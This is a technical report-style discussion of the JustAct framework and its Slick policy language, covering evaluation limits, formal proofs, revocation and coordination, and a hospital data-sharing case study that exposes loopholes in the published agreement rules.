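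Seaso avoids the problem by giving every term a type, and Esterhuyse proves that Seaso programs always have finite models. Slick has no types, and no algorithm can tell in general which Slick policies would finish. Nested facts can encode the successive states of a computer program, with one rule for each kind of step. If a policy author adds `error if program halts.`, the policy is valid exactly when the program runs forever, so deciding validity in general would mean solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

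Agents who have to check one another's policies cannot rely on waiting for a check to finish. Esterhuyse imagines that Amy justifies processing Bob's medical data with a program in Prolog, an older logic language whose programs may run forever. Amy has checked the program successfully, but three hours later the auditor's attempt times out. The auditor cannot tell whether the program is invalid or whether Amy wrote it to defeat the check. Agreeing on a time limit would not help, because a fast machine might finish within the limit when a slow one does not.

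Slick limits the computation instead. In the thesis, the limit is on how deeply facts may nest, for example ten levels. In the later definition, it is on the number of inference steps, with 30,000 allowed in the hospital case study. In both, `error` counts as true for a policy that exceeds the limit, so the policy is invalid.

Declaring a policy invalid when it reaches the limit keeps the agents in agreement about which policies are useless. It also prevents Dan from hiding an error behind a long, pointless derivation. If the software took the less drastic option of keeping the facts found so far, he could pad a policy so that it stopped before reaching the error. However, the limit also makes some harmless policies invalid. If every new fact counts as a step, a plain list of a little over 15,000 patients is too long, because each entry also yields a `says` fact. The agents can agree on a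 higher limit, but only in advance.

Limiting steps has a practical advantage over limiting depth. Consider a rule that pairs up any two true facts:

```
pair X Y if X and Y.
x.
```

There are 26 facts nested up to three levels deep, 458,330 up to five levels, and about 210 billion up to six. A limit of ten levels guarantees that the computation ends, but it would take longer than a human lifetime. A limit of 30,000 steps stops it almost immediately.

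On the other hand, a step limit makes validity depend on how the software goes about its work. The alternating fixpoint can begin by assuming that every `not` condition holds, as above, or that none does. On programs with finitely many possible facts, both routes lead to the same answer. Now take this policy:

```
count zero.
count (next N) if count N and not stop.
stop.
```

Only `count zero` and `stop` are true, because `stop` blocks the counting rule. Software that first assumes that no `not` condition holds never starts counting and reaches this result quickly. Software that first assumes that every `not` condition holds counts upwards until it reaches the step limit, then declares the policy invalid. A depth limit causes the same problem because the terms nest more deeply as the count rises. Two correct interpreters could therefore disagree about whether a policy is valid. Agents that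 run different software would have to agree on the method of computation and what counts as a step, as well as the limit.

### What evaluation costs

Without nested facts, evaluation always finishes. *Efficient Computation of the Well-Founded Semantics over Big Data* cites the standard result, a 1991 theorem that the data complexity is polynomial. If the rules stay fixed and only the number of plain facts grows, the running time therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data.

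Lonc and Truszczyński, in *On the problem of computing the well-founded semantics*, report that for finite programs without variables, the alternating fixpoint takes on the order of |At(P)| × size(P) steps, where |At(P)| is the number of different atoms and size(P) counts every occurrence of an atom. This is because one pass through the rules takes time proportional to their size, and each round before the last settles at least one more atom. A policy with 1,000 atoms and 10,000 occurrences would need about ten million steps at worst. They found this hard to improve on in general. They give a faster method for programs whose rules have at most one condition without `not`, but many useful Slick rules have several such conditions.

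Both results make computing validity look easier than it is when peers write rules for one another. The polynomial bound assumes a fixed set of rules, but here the agents keep adding rules. To apply the bound of Lonc and Truszczyński, one must first write out every rule for every combination of names, and a rule with ten variables and a hundred possible names has 10^20 instances. Good software avoids listing most of these instances, but a hostile author can try to make that difficult.

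With nested facts and no limit, evaluation may never end. Slick's step limit ensures that evaluation ends, but not that it ends quickly. Slick's designers describe a step as applying a rule whose conditions are met, so time spent on failed searches for a match may not count towards the limit. Esterhuyse mentions that users can configure the interpreter with further restrictions, such as a maximum number of true facts.

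### What the Rocq proofs cover

JustAct's designers have formalised the structure of Slick's rules and policies in the proof checker Rocq. Rocq has verified that software can always decide whether a rule is safe, and that a safe rule stays safe when the system adds the name of the rule's author.

A proof also shows that the validity of any Slick policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the correct yes or no. However, the proof assumes that evaluating a policy always ends. The function `eval`, which turns a policy into its list of true facts, is a parameter in the Rocq text, with a name and a type but no definition. Its type is a function from policies to finite lists, and Rocq requires every function to return a result. The proof then only has to look for `error` in a finite list.

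The proof would still hold if `eval` returned an empty list for every policy, which would make every policy valid. Rocq has therefore not checked that Slick follows the well-founded semantics, that the step limit works, or that unknown facts stay off the list of true ones. The proofs also don't cover the parser that reads a policy's text. For all of this, agents have to rely on the Rust interpreter and its prose description.

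One benefit of leaving `eval` open is that the theorems about JustAct hold for any evaluation function of the right type. The designers think a useful definition of `eval` would be easy to write, but one that captures exactly what the Rust code does would be harder. They plan to formalise the missing parts in Rocq later. A full definition would have to specify how to count steps and where the fixpoint starts, and while writing it the designers could reconsider what an unknown `error` should mean.

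## When does invalidity make a peer's action forbidden?

In JustAct, a policy's validity matters only when an agent presents that policy to show that an action is permitted. If Amy sends a message containing only `error.`, the resulting policy is invalid, but everyone can carry on working. Amy's error rules can therefore stop Bob only if he has to present them.

### From a rule to an action

A message becomes a statement when its author issues it. Only the author can issue it, but anyone who has received it may pass it on. In a distributed system, the author's digital signature would show where it came from. An agreement is a message that the agents jointly accept as a basis for action.

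To act, an agent (the actor) chooses one agreement as the basis of the action and adds any other messages that seem useful. The software adds a message that identifies the actor with a fact such as `actor bob`. Together, these messages form the payload. The software extracts a single policy from the payload, including the `says` facts that record who wrote what, and works out which facts are true.

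Some of these facts are effects, which connect the policy to the outside world. In the version of JustAct for data exchange, `bob reads data1` is an effect, and Bob is the agent who can carry it out. Bob first enacts the action, which puts it on record, and then asks the data store for data1, citing the action as justification.

An action is permitted if it is valid, sourced and based. These conditions refer to a configuration c, which is a snapshot of the statements, the enacted actions and the agreements at one moment:

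```
valid:    error is not true in the policy extracted from the payload
sourced:  every message in the payload is a statement in c
based:    the basis is in the payload and is an agreement in c
```

JustAct calls agents well-behaved if they take only permitted actions, and leaves it to each system to decide how to enforce this. The prototype relies on audits to find forbidden actions later, so it logs everything. Its data store checks that the action Bob names is on record and has the effect he asks for, but not that the action was permitted.

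### Bob wants to read data1

Amy has written `error if bob reads data1.` and Bob has issued the statement `bob reads data1.` Suppose Amy's message is the only agreement. Bob's payload then yields this policy:

```
error and amy says error if bob reads data1.
actor bob and bob says (actor bob).
bob reads data1 and bob says (bob reads data1).
```

The action is sourced, because the authors have issued all the messages, and it is based on a current agreement. But `error` is true, so the action isn't valid, and Bob may not take it. If Bob leaves out Amy's message, the action has no basis. Adding messages doesn't help either, because the action has the effect Bob wants only if `bob reads data1` is true, and Amy's rule then makes `error` true. Even the self-contradictory rules that make facts unknown don't help Bob here, because an unknown fact isn't an effect.

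Now suppose that the only agreement is a message with no rules in it, and that Amy has issued her rule as an ordinary statement. Bob's payload consists of the empty agreement, the message `actor bob` and his own statement. He leaves out Amy's statement because including it would make his action forbidden. Without it, the extracted policy contains no error rule, so the action is valid. The action is also sourced and based, and therefore permitted, even if Bob and every auditor have read Amy's statement.

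Suppose the agents accept both messages as agreements to satisfy everybody. Bob needs only one of them as a basis for his action, so he picks the empty one. Agreements are alternatives, so accepting another one can only permit more actions. Rules that are meant to apply together have to be in the same message, and Amy's rule binds Bob only if every current agreement contains it. If there are no agreements, no action has a basis, so every action is forbidden.

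### What the actor can leave out

The freedom to leave messages out protects the agents from sabotage. The 2024 version of *JustAct* gives the example of Anton, a troublemaker. The agreement makes it an error to access data without authorisation from each of its owners, and names the administrator as an owner of all data. Anton then states that Anton owns the X-rays too. Anyone who put this statement in a payload would need Anton's authorisation as well as the administrator's, so nobody does, and Anton's claim has no effect. If every statement counted automatically, any agent could halt the whole system by issuing `error.`

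But JustAct has no built-in way to tell Anton's interference from Amy's sincere objection. If Amy's wishes are to count for more than Anton's, the agreement has to provide for it. For example, it could contain these rules:

```
error if Reader reads data1
  and not amy says (amy authorises Reader).
error if Speaker says (Other says Fact).
```

The last rule stops Bob from writing Amy's authorisation on her behalf, apart from the loophole for unknown facts. He must find and include a message in which Amy authorises him. If she stays silent, no such message exists, so she no longer has to object to anything.

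An agreement that instead lets Amy opt out may look almost as protective:

```
error if Reader reads data1
  and amy says (amy objects to Reader).
```

It gives Amy no protection, because Bob can leave out her objection. An agreement can force Bob to supply a message by making the payload invalid without it, but this doesn't work for messages that count against him.

| The only agreement | Amy's statement | Can Bob justify reading data1? |
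|---|---|---|
| Error if Bob reads data1 | any | no |
| No rules | error if Bob reads data1 | yes, by leaving it out |
| Error if Amy objects to the reader | Amy objects to Bob | yes, by leaving it out |
| Error unless Amy authorises the reader | none | no |
| Error unless Amy authorises the reader | Amy authorises Bob | yes |

Amy can also attach restrictions to something that others need. An actor who uses a message has to take all of its rules, so under the agreement that requires her authorisation, Amy might issue:

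```
amy authorises Reader if Reader reads data1.
error if dan reads data1.
```

Anyone except Dan can use this message. Dan needs the authorisation but can't have it without the prohibition. This works only if Amy never authorises Dan in a separate message without the error rule.

JustAct suggests `error if actor dan.` to exclude Dan from using a message. Here that rule would leave a gap, because the actor need not be the agent who carries out the effect. Carl could enact an action whose payload makes `dan reads data1` true, and Dan could then read the file, justified by Carl's action. Either Amy has to name the effect, as above, or the agreement has to ensure that actors produce effects only for themselves, as the agreement in JustAct's hospital study does.

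A restriction of this kind covers only the actions whose payloads contain the message. If Amy authorises Bob to read data1 and adds `error if bob writes summary1.`, Bob can read the data in one action and write the summary in another that doesn't need Amy's message. Amy also can't limit Bob to a single reading, because the three conditions apply to each action separately, regardless of what Bob has done before. The 2024 version of *JustAct* counts this independence as a strength, because one agent's misconduct never makes another agent's actions forbidden.

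The actor also has to find a payload that works. Bob can't include every statement he knows, since one unhelpful message may make `error` true. Thirty statements can be combined in more than a billion ways, and each combination can be tried with each agreement. The designers regard this search as a main weakness of the framework. In practice, Bob would probably ask Amy for the authorisation he needs. The auditor's job is much easier, because the auditor only has to check the payload Bob chose.

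### Why Amy cannot take back an authorisation

Suppose the agreement requires Amy's authorisation and Amy authorises Bob on Monday. On Tuesday she changes her mind and issues `error if bob reads data1.` On Wednesday Bob assembles a payload from the agreement, Monday's authorisation and his own statement that he reads data1. His action is permitted. The policy is valid because Tuesday's message isn't in it, Monday's message is still a statement because JustAct has no way to withdraw one, and the agreement hasn't changed.

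Amy might have tried to prepare for this on Monday:

```
amy authorises bob if not amy withdraws.
```

That fails for the same reason. Bob leaves out the message that says `amy withdraws`, and the authorisation follows.

No wording of a later statement could work, as the definitions show. Let S be the set of statements and A the set of agreements. Bob can justify an effect e if

```
there are  m in A  and  E ⊆ S  such that the policy extracted from
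m, "actor bob" and E is valid and makes e true
```

If Amy issues more statements, S grows to a set S′. Every subset E of S is also a subset of S′, so any payload that worked before still works. Although Slick is non-monotonic, Bob chooses whether to include new statements in his policy, so they can add to his options but never reduce them.

Unlike JustAct, some systems let a revocation take effect on its own. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) deals with local-first software, in which each user's device works on its own copy of the data and exchanges changes later. In its simpler models, agents can grant capabilities but not revoke them, and new information never makes an authorised event unauthorised. Once the model includes revocation, news of a revocation can change the verdict on an event that has already happened. If JustAct worked like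 that, Bob could act in good faith before he learned of Amy's withdrawal, and an auditor could later judge his action forbidden.

Amy can ask the group to replace the agreement. The new one has to exclude Monday's authorisation explicitly or require a different form of authorisation. If it repeats the old rule, Bob can use Monday's message with the new basis. All the agents have to accept the change, which is burdensome to repeat each time a patient withdraws consent.

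The usual alternative is to make the person seeking access prove that the authorisation is still good. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) describes a system in which a credential can require a named third party's proof that some condition holds. The third party stops issuing proofs once somebody has revoked the credential. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023) expresses a similar idea in logic. If Amy delegates authority to Carl, what Carl attests on Tuesday counts as Amy's word only if Amy attests that she had not revoked the authority up to some later time.

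These methods require a proof instead of relying on the absence of a revocation, which Bob could fake by leaving out a message. They also bear on an older dispute about whether revocation needs a non-monotonic logic, as some researchers had suggested. Halpern and van der Meyden showed in *A logical reconstruction of SPKI* that a monotonic logic can capture both revocation and expiry dates in SPKI, a scheme for certificates that grant permissions.

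Agents can do something similar in Slick if the agreement contains the date:

```
today day12.
error if Reader reads data1 and today Day
  and not amy says (amy authorises Reader on Day).
error if Speaker says (Other says Fact).
```

Amy now issues a new authorisation for Bob each day and withdraws permission by not issuing the next one. Bob can't reuse yesterday's authorisation, because even if he adds `today day11.` to the payload, `today day12` remains true and he still needs an authorisation for that day. However, Bob can't read the data whenever Amy, or a service acting for her, fails to issue the day's authorisation. A withdrawal may also not take effect for up to a day. Shorter periods would reduce this delay but require more messages.

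### Which results last

Several of these observations are theorems that the designers have checked in Rocq. They call a change of configuration growing if it preserves every existing statement and every enacted action. Agreements may come and go. Every update in their data exchange system is growing in this sense, and the following results hold:

- A valid action stays valid, because validity depends only on the payload and the language.
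- A sourced action stays sourced, because statements don't disappear.
- The effects of enacted actions remain enacted.
- An action that is based on a current agreement may lose its basis, because the agents can remove the agreement.

The main theorem combines these results. If an action is permitted now and its basis is still an agreement at some later time, the action is permitted then too. The theorems follow almost directly from the definitions, so their value is in showing that the definitions fit together.

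The designers also claim, more broadly, that nothing can later refute a decision that an action is permitted, even if the agreements change. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the basis still to be an agreement, because the designers judge each action by the configuration in which the actor took it. Suppose Bob reads data1 on Monday under an agreement that the group replaces on Tuesday. Taking the same action on Wednesday would be forbidden, but Monday's action still counts as permitted.

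An auditor can't establish this from Wednesday's configuration alone, because it contains only the agreements in force on Wednesday. The January 2025 version of *JustAct* handled the problem more explicitly by attaching a time to every agreement. An action was permitted only if its justification (an earlier name for the payload) consisted of statements, contained its basis and was valid, and the time of the basis was current. Only the last of these four conditions could fail later. In the running example, Amy and Bob's agreement for time 1 requires Amy to confirm any action, and their agreement for time 2 is empty. Bob then deletes some data at time 2 without Amy's confirmation. Since the agents keep a shared record of the agreements for each time, any later auditor can see that Bob didn't need her confirmation.

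The current definition has no times in it, so an auditor needs other records:

- the action itself, with its actor, its basis and the signed messages in its payload
- a history of the agreements, together with evidence of when the actor acted
- evidence that the authors had issued the messages by then

The last item is easy to overlook, because a signature proves that Amy wrote the authorisation but not when she wrote it. If Bob reads the data on Monday but doesn't get Amy's authorisation until Tuesday, the payload he shows on Wednesday still looks good. The prototype prevents this by refusing to record an action unless the actor has already received every message in its payload. A fully distributed system would need a substitute for this check, such as a log with trustworthy timestamps. If a message in the payload still isn't a statement at the time of the audit, a strict auditor can at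 least be sure that it wasn't one when Bob acted.

The statements that Bob left out don't affect the result, so the auditor doesn't need them. The other agents may therefore delete old messages to save space, but Bob has to keep the payloads of his own actions. The auditor also has to find out that an action took place, so the system must not let actors hide their actions.

Persistent effects could also allow unwanted access. Under the designers' rules, an agent may carry out any effect of an enacted action, and the data store checks only that the action is on record. As described, these rules would let Bob use Monday's action to read data1 again months later, after the group has replaced the agreement. The policies identify data by name, not content, so he could also read any new scans the hospital had since added under that name. A real system would probably need to limit how often, or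 for how long, an action grants access.

### What the agents have to synchronise

Statements can spread slowly because missing one does limited harm. If Carl hasn't seen Amy's authorisation, he may fail to find a payload that would have worked, but this won't lead him to take a forbidden action. However, if he hasn't heard that the group has replaced the agreement, he may act on the old one in good faith, and his action will be forbidden.

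This difference is an instance of the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"). As *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains, monotonic programs give consistent results without coordination between the machines that run them, while non-monotonic programs need coordination at run time. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves both claims in a formal model. Its example of a problem that needs coordination is distributed garbage collection, which means freeing memory that no machine still uses. A machine that has found no reference to a piece of memory can't safely free it, because another machine may hold one.

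Whether Bob has a usable payload is monotonic in the statements, as the argument about revocation showed, but whether a message is still an agreement is not, because news of its removal changes the answer from yes to no. *Complete CALM* (2026) points out that earlier results on the CALM theorem show only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, which leaves open how to organise it. JustAct's designers confine coordination to the agreements, which they expect to change rarely. Statements can spread by gossip, with agents forwarding messages to one another at their own pace.

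The agents could avoid even this synchronisation by treating every statement from one trusted author as an agreement. But then they could never remove an agreement, and since agreements are alternatives, the set of permitted actions could only grow. As a compromise, the agents can fix in advance when each agreement applies. In an example from the 2024 version of *JustAct*, they synchronise once to settle the agreements for times 100 to 500, and then only need to agree on the current time.

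One could instead put every rule on a distributed ledger, a record that many computers keep in identical copies. SmartAccess, a system for controlling access to medical records, stores its policies this way. The JustAct paper argues that agents would then have to synchronise rules that have nothing to do with their own actions, and that a ledger is unsuitable for private rules, such as a hospital's rule that releases certain scans for research if a patient called Caterina consents. With JustAct, the hospital can send the rule and Caterina's consent to Dan alone, and Dan has to show them only to an auditor with special permission.

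However, a ledger could solve some problems that JustAct leaves open. If the software checked each action against all the rules on the ledger, Amy's objection would bind Bob as soon as she recorded it. She could also revoke an authorisation without asking the group to change the agreement. If the ledger recorded actions too, she could limit Bob to a single reading. But Anton's false claim to own the X-rays would also bind everyone, and any agent could record `error.` and stop all work. The group would need further rules about who may object to what, and would still need a way to keep some rules private.

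The two approaches can be combined, and the designers suggest a ledger as one way to synchronise the agreements while statements spread by gossip. They also think it is worth investigating Canton, a ledger system in which agents synchronise only the parts of the record that concern them. They haven't yet tested any of this between real organisations. Their prototype simulates all the agents on one machine with shared memory, so every agent sees a new agreement immediately.

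## What happened when the approach was tried on hospital data?

Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), who designed JustAct, have tested it on one substantial case. They rebuilt part of Brane, a medical data system that keeps each organisation's policy separate, and ran five scenarios on the result. The scenarios are good evidence of what agents can express in JustAct, but much weaker evidence that the rules hold against an agent that wants to get round them.

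### Brane and its four roles

Brane is part of a Dutch research project called Enabling Personalized Interventions (EPI), whose partners began work in 2019. The researchers wanted to build software models of individual patients and use them to predict how treatments would turn out (Alsayed Kassem, Allaart and colleagues, 2024, *Building a Digital Health Twin for Personalized Intervention*). The data for such models is scattered. A stroke patient may have records at a hospital, a rehabilitation clinic and a nursing home, and privacy law makes it hard to pool them. The partners included three hospitals, one of them St. Antonius, and SURF, which provides computing services for Dutch research.

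*Brane* (2021) introduced the system as a framework for running applications across several sites. A researcher writes a workflow, which is a set of tasks that can use one another's results, and the software finds machines to run them. Four kinds of service are involved:

- A driver submits a workflow and reads its result.
- The planner assigns each task to a worker.
- A checker approves or refuses planned tasks according to its own organisation's policy.
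- A worker runs approved tasks, reading the program and the data and writing the result.

Each organisation has its own drivers, checkers and workers, and only the planner is central. According to Alsayed Kassem and colleagues, a checker reviews each task when the planner proposes it and again just before a worker runs it, since the policy may have changed in between. A policy's owner chooses how much of it other organisations can see. In *The EPI framework*, Alsayed Kassem, Müller and colleagues (2025) contrast this with Mahiru, a data-sharing platform that sends all policy information to whichever site is coordinating the work. They consider that infeasible in medicine, where some policies are private.

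### A simulation with invented behaviour

In the rebuilt version, each organisation or user is a single agent that can act as driver, checker and worker. The software, written in Rust, keeps all data in one central store and logs every message, action and access. Each agent runs a short script that lists the events it waits for and what it does when they occur. St. Antonius and SURF are real organisations, but the designers invented their behaviour. They also invented three users: Amy, previously a patient and now a data scientist; Bob, a bookkeeper; and Dan, a troublemaker.

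Brane's checkers can refuse a task before it runs. The simulation relies on later audits instead, so the experiment didn't test prevention, which a hospital would presumably care about most.

### The initial agreement

Every scenario starts with the same agreement, whose nominal author is an agent called `consortium`. A task's name includes its driver, as in `(amy count-patients)`, and a piece of data's name includes the task that produces it, as in `((amy count-patients) num-patients)`. The rules below are slightly simplified from the 2026 revision of the article.

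Nobody may forge another agent's authorship, and only a task's driver may define its inputs. A similar rule covers outputs.

```
error if Sayer says (Other says Fact).
error if Sayer says ((Driver Name) has input Data)
  and diff {Sayer Driver}.
```

A task can't run unless the tasks that produce its inputs have run too.

```
error if Task executed and Task has input (Earlier Label)
  and not Earlier executed.
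```

If the actor claims to have run a task, the action has the effect that the actor reads the task's inputs and writes its outputs. No other agent's rules may create such effects.

```
Worker reads Data if actor Worker
  and Worker says (Task executed) and Task has input Data.
```

Reading requires authorisation from every party that the data involves.

```
error if Worker reads Data and Task has input Data
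  and Worker says (Task executed) and Data involves Party
  and not Party says (authorise read of Data for Task by Worker).
```

Data involves whoever controls it, and the involvement passes to anything computed from it.

```
Data involves Party if Party controls Data.
(Task Label) involves Party if Data involves Party
  and Task has input Data and Task has output Label.
```

If the hospital controls its patient records, it is also involved in a count of the patients and in any chart drawn from that count. It can block each step by not authorising it, without having to say why.

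### Amy counts the patients

In the first scenario, Amy wants to know how many patients St. Antonius has. The agents issue these statements:

1. SURF's message `surf 1` states that its task `(surf utils)` has run and has produced `entry-count`, a program that counts the entries in a dataset.
2. In `amy 1`, Amy defines the task `(amy count-patients)`. Its inputs are SURF's program and the hospital's dataset `patients`, and its output is `num-patients`. Nobody can run it yet, because no message shows that the dataset exists.
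3. In `st-antonius 1`, the hospital states that its task `(st-antonius patients-2024)` produces `patients`, that the task has run and that the hospital controls the dataset.
4. Dan copies the idea. His message `dan 1` contains a single line, which states that Dan controls `patients`.
5. The hospital decides to run Amy's task itself, because the work is small and the records are sensitive. In `st-antonius 2` it authorises itself to read `patients` for that task and states that the task has run.

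The hospital then acts with a payload consisting of the agreement, `surf 1`, `amy 1` and its own two messages, plus the usual line that identifies the actor. The action passes JustAct's permission test, so the hospital may read the program and the records and write the count to the store.

Everyone leaves `dan 1` out of the payload, as they did with Anton's claim to own the X-rays, because the hospital would otherwise need Dan's authorisation as well. The hospital puts its own claim in the same message that shows the dataset exists. Esterhuyse and colleagues argue that this gives other agents a reason to accept the claim, because they need the rest of the message.

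Amy still has to read the count. She issues `amy 2`, which defines a task `(amy end)` with `num-patients` as its only input and states that the task has run. She could act at once, but the designers say the action would be forbidden. She needs `st-antonius 2` to show that the count exists and `st-antonius 1` to show that the records behind it exist. Once she includes `st-antonius 1`, the hospital's control of the records applies. That control extends to the count, which nobody has authorised Amy to read. She can't write the authorisation herself because the agreement forbids forgery, so she waits.

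The hospital concludes that the bare number isn't sensitive and authorises Amy in `st-antonius 3`. Amy then acts with every message except Dan's and reads the count.

### Why Amy doesn't have to wait

Under the rules as printed, Amy has a shortcut. The agreement requires some message to state that the earlier task has run, but the message need not come from the agent who ran it. Amy can therefore issue this line:

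```
(amy count-patients) executed.
```

She combines it with `amy 2` and the agreement, leaving out `amy 1` and all the hospital's messages. The payload now mentions a counting task with no inputs, so nothing connects the count to the patient records. The count involves nobody, and Amy may read it as soon as the hospital has written it to the store.

Dan can do something worse:

```
(st-antonius patients-2024) executed.
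(dan peek) has input ((st-antonius patients-2024) patients).
(dan peek) executed.
```

If the payload contains only this message and the agreement, it is true that Dan reads `patients`. The payload contains no statement that the hospital controls the records, so Dan needs no authorisation. An auditor would have to conclude that JustAct permitted Dan to read them.

These results come from working through the published rules, not from running the code, which may contain rules that the article leaves out. The article still describes a requirement that a task be ready before it runs, but the agreement printed in it has no such rule. The version in Esterhuyse's thesis does. In that version, only the hospital may mark its own task as ready, and it does so in the message that claims control of the records. Dan has to include that message, so he needs the hospital's authorisation. Amy's shortcut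 still works there, because she is the driver of the counting task and can mark it as ready herself.

Both shortcuts work because the actor can leave out unwelcome messages, here the hospital's claim to control the records. The group could stop Dan by writing into the agreement itself that `patients` involves St. Antonius. Stopping Amy is harder because a driver can describe the same task twice, once with its inputs and once without. The agreement would have to require readers to present the description that the hospital relied on when it ran the task.

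These faults are in one agreement and don't show that JustAct can't protect patient records. But experts in the language made them in an agreement of only twelve short rules. The scenario couldn't have exposed the faults, because Dan makes only one clumsy attempt to interfere and Amy is scripted to wait.

### The other four scenarios

The second scenario spreads one workflow over several organisations. Bob wants to know how many patients have consented to the processing of their data. He defines four tasks: provide a filtering program, apply it to the records, count the remaining records and read the result. The St. Antonius hospital won't run Bob's unknown program on its own machines, but it trusts SURF with the records, and SURF accepts the risk of running the program. They negotiate this outside the system and then issue only the resulting statements. SURF states that it runs the filter,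 and the hospital states that it runs the count and authorises the necessary reads.

Here `executed` does not guarantee that a step has finished. The policies would permit the hospital to count the filtered records before SURF had produced them, because SURF's statement is already available for the payload. In practice, the hospital has to wait until the filtered records are in the store.

In the third scenario, Amy's and Bob's workflows run at the same time. Once the patient dataset is available, neither workflow depends on the other, so if Amy's agent crashes at the start, Bob still gets his answer.

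In the fourth scenario, St. Antonius publishes part of its policy as Slick rules, which Brane doesn't allow. A hospital using Brane can tell SURF about its policy by other means, but this has no connection to SURF's authorisations. In the thesis version, St. Antonius declares itself and SURF highly trusted, trusts any agent that either of them declares highly trusted, and authorises trusted workers to run any task. SURF can then define a task that reads the patient records and run it without asking the hospital. SURF could also vouch for another worker, who would get the same access but couldn't pass it on.

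The hospital sends another message only to SURF, because the message names three patients. It is meant to authorise tasks on the basis of patients' consent, but the scenario describes no action that uses it. The check for missing consent in the printed rules depends on a fact that no rule produces, so it never finds anything missing. In the thesis version, a single claim by anyone that somebody consents would be enough to authorise the task. In the revised article, the message authorises nothing, because the agreement now requires authorisations in a different form. JustAct also has no rule to stop SURF from forwarding the names to Dan.

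In the last scenario, the agents replace the agreement. SURF regrets having given away its counting program without conditions, and the hospital wants to release the patient count while keeping control of the records. The new agreement lets a party declare data insensitive, which ends that party's involvement in the data. The hospital declares `num-patients` insensitive, and from then on anyone may read the number.

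The change for SURF doesn't work as printed. The new line is `(surf utils) involves surf.`, which names the task that produced the program. In the revised article, anyone who reads data needs authorisation from the parties it involves, so the line should name `((surf utils) entry-count)` instead. The printed line seems to be left over from the thesis, where involvement applied to tasks.

Later, an administrator suspects that Dan has obtained sensitive data and empties the list of agreements. This forbids every new action until the administrator learns that the alarm was false and restores the agreement. Emptying the list is a simple way to halt honest agents, but it would not have stopped Dan, because the prototype's store doesn't check permission.

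### How the designers scored the result

Esterhuyse and colleagues evaluate the rebuilt system against eleven desirable characteristics, six that Brane already has and five that would be new. As they discuss the scenarios, they mark each point as for or against one of these characteristics. The table gives the number of marks in the revised article.

| Characteristic | Already in Brane | For | Against |
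|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists can define workflows and read results | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Engineers can supply lasting inputs for workflows | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Each organisation's policies regulate the use of data | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Organisations control who sees their policies | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Unrelated work by others doesn't hold agents up | yes | 3 | 0 |
| Agents agree on what they may do | yes | 4 | 2 |
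| Organisations can share policies and delegate control | no | 3 | 0 |
| Policies that users can see determine who has power over whom | no | 1 | 0 |
| Auditors reliably detect violations | no | 1 | 0 |
| Agents can prove that their actions are permitted | no | 1 | 0 |
| Policies are easy to change while the system runs | no | 3 | 0 |

The negative mark about organisations' policies concerns the message with patients' names, because the hospital could control who saw it only by means outside JustAct. The other two concern complexity, because agents have to reason about many interacting statements, and a hospital that publishes rules instead of finished authorisations passes some of that reasoning on to its partners. These marks made more sense in the thesis, where the characteristic was that agents could reason about their roles straightforwardly, than in the article, which changed the wording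 but kept the marks.

The designers conclude that the system has all eleven characteristics to some extent. One worked example is enough evidence for some of them. The fourth scenario shows that a hospital can delegate authorisation, and the fifth shows that a group can change basic rules without rewriting the software. In the fifth, the agents changed the definition of involvement by replacing a message, whereas Brane had that definition fixed in its code.

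An example is much weaker evidence for characteristics that have to hold whatever the agents do. The mark for regulating the use of data rests on the claim that nobody could justify running Amy's task without the hospital's authorisation, and the shortcuts cast doubt on that. The mark for detecting violations also has little evidence to support it, because no agent takes a forbidden action in any of the scenarios as described. The log would probably have been enough for an auditor to detect one, since it records everything on one machine, but separate organisations would have no such log unless they built one.

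### What the experiment left unmeasured

The article calls the performance acceptable but gives no timings. The thesis reports average times over ten runs of each scenario, ranging from 0.8 milliseconds for changing the agreement to about 2 milliseconds for the concurrent workflows. All the agents shared one computer's memory, so these figures exclude the time needed to send messages over a network. The scenarios also involved at most a few dozen short messages, so the figures do not show how the time would grow with hundreds of organisations or thousands of patients.

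The timings also leave out the search for a payload. Amy's script lists the six facts she must wait for, one from each of six messages. The designers had therefore already worked out which statements would justify her action, and the software only had to collect them. The article states that it doesn't analyse how much computation this search would take for the case study. If a real data scientist had to ask a policy expert which messages to include, that would take far longer than the milliseconds measured.

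The designers didn't study whether hospital staff can write or understand Slick policies. They expect people who work with Brane to be familiar with ideas such as agreements, audits and burdens of proof, which is plausible. But the faults in the consent message and in SURF's new rule suggest that knowing the ideas isn't enough to get the rules right. The designers also didn't run Brane and the rebuilt version side by side, so it is unclear how much effort the new flexibility adds or saves.

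They propose next to run the agents on separate machines, connect them to Brane's existing data storage and add the planners and workers that Brane already automates. In their overview of EPI, Alsayed Kassem and colleagues report funding to integrate the project's results into AMdEX, a Dutch data-sharing initiative, but they don't mention JustAct. There seems to be no published account of a hospital using JustAct, or of anyone outside the group repeating or assessing the experiment. The group has released its code and scripts, so an outsider could run Amy's and Dan's shortcuts through the interpreter to check whether the working agreement allows them, as the printed one does.

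## How do these rules differ from norms, duties and sanctions?

The hospital agreement could stop agents from justifying certain actions, but it could not require anyone to act. Suppose St. Antonius had let Dan's institute use Amy's X-rays on condition that it deleted them within a year. If the institute kept them, it would take no action, so JustAct would have no payload to check. Other languages can deal with such a case. Their rules are norms, which set out what an agent may, must or must not do, and which the agent may still be able to break.

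### May, must and can

Most norm languages use some of these five ideas:

- A permission lets Dan read the scans.
- A prohibition requires Dan not to read them.
- An obligation requires Dan to do something, such as deleting a copy.
- A power lets an agent change what others may or must do. Amy has one if her consent makes it permissible for Dan to read the scans.
- A sanction is a response to someone's breaking or keeping a norm. It is usually a penalty but can be a reward.

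A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) writes this as F(p | q) ≡ O(¬p | q), which means that p is forbidden in situation q exactly when not doing p is obligatory there.

Permission is more ambiguous. Dan may be free to read the scans because nobody has forbidden it, or because somebody has expressly allowed it. The second kind is called strong permission, and it overrides a prohibition. JustAct has only the weaker kind built in, since a payload is valid as long as `error` isn't true. To get strong permission, the agents have to write an agreement that requires Amy's authorisation.

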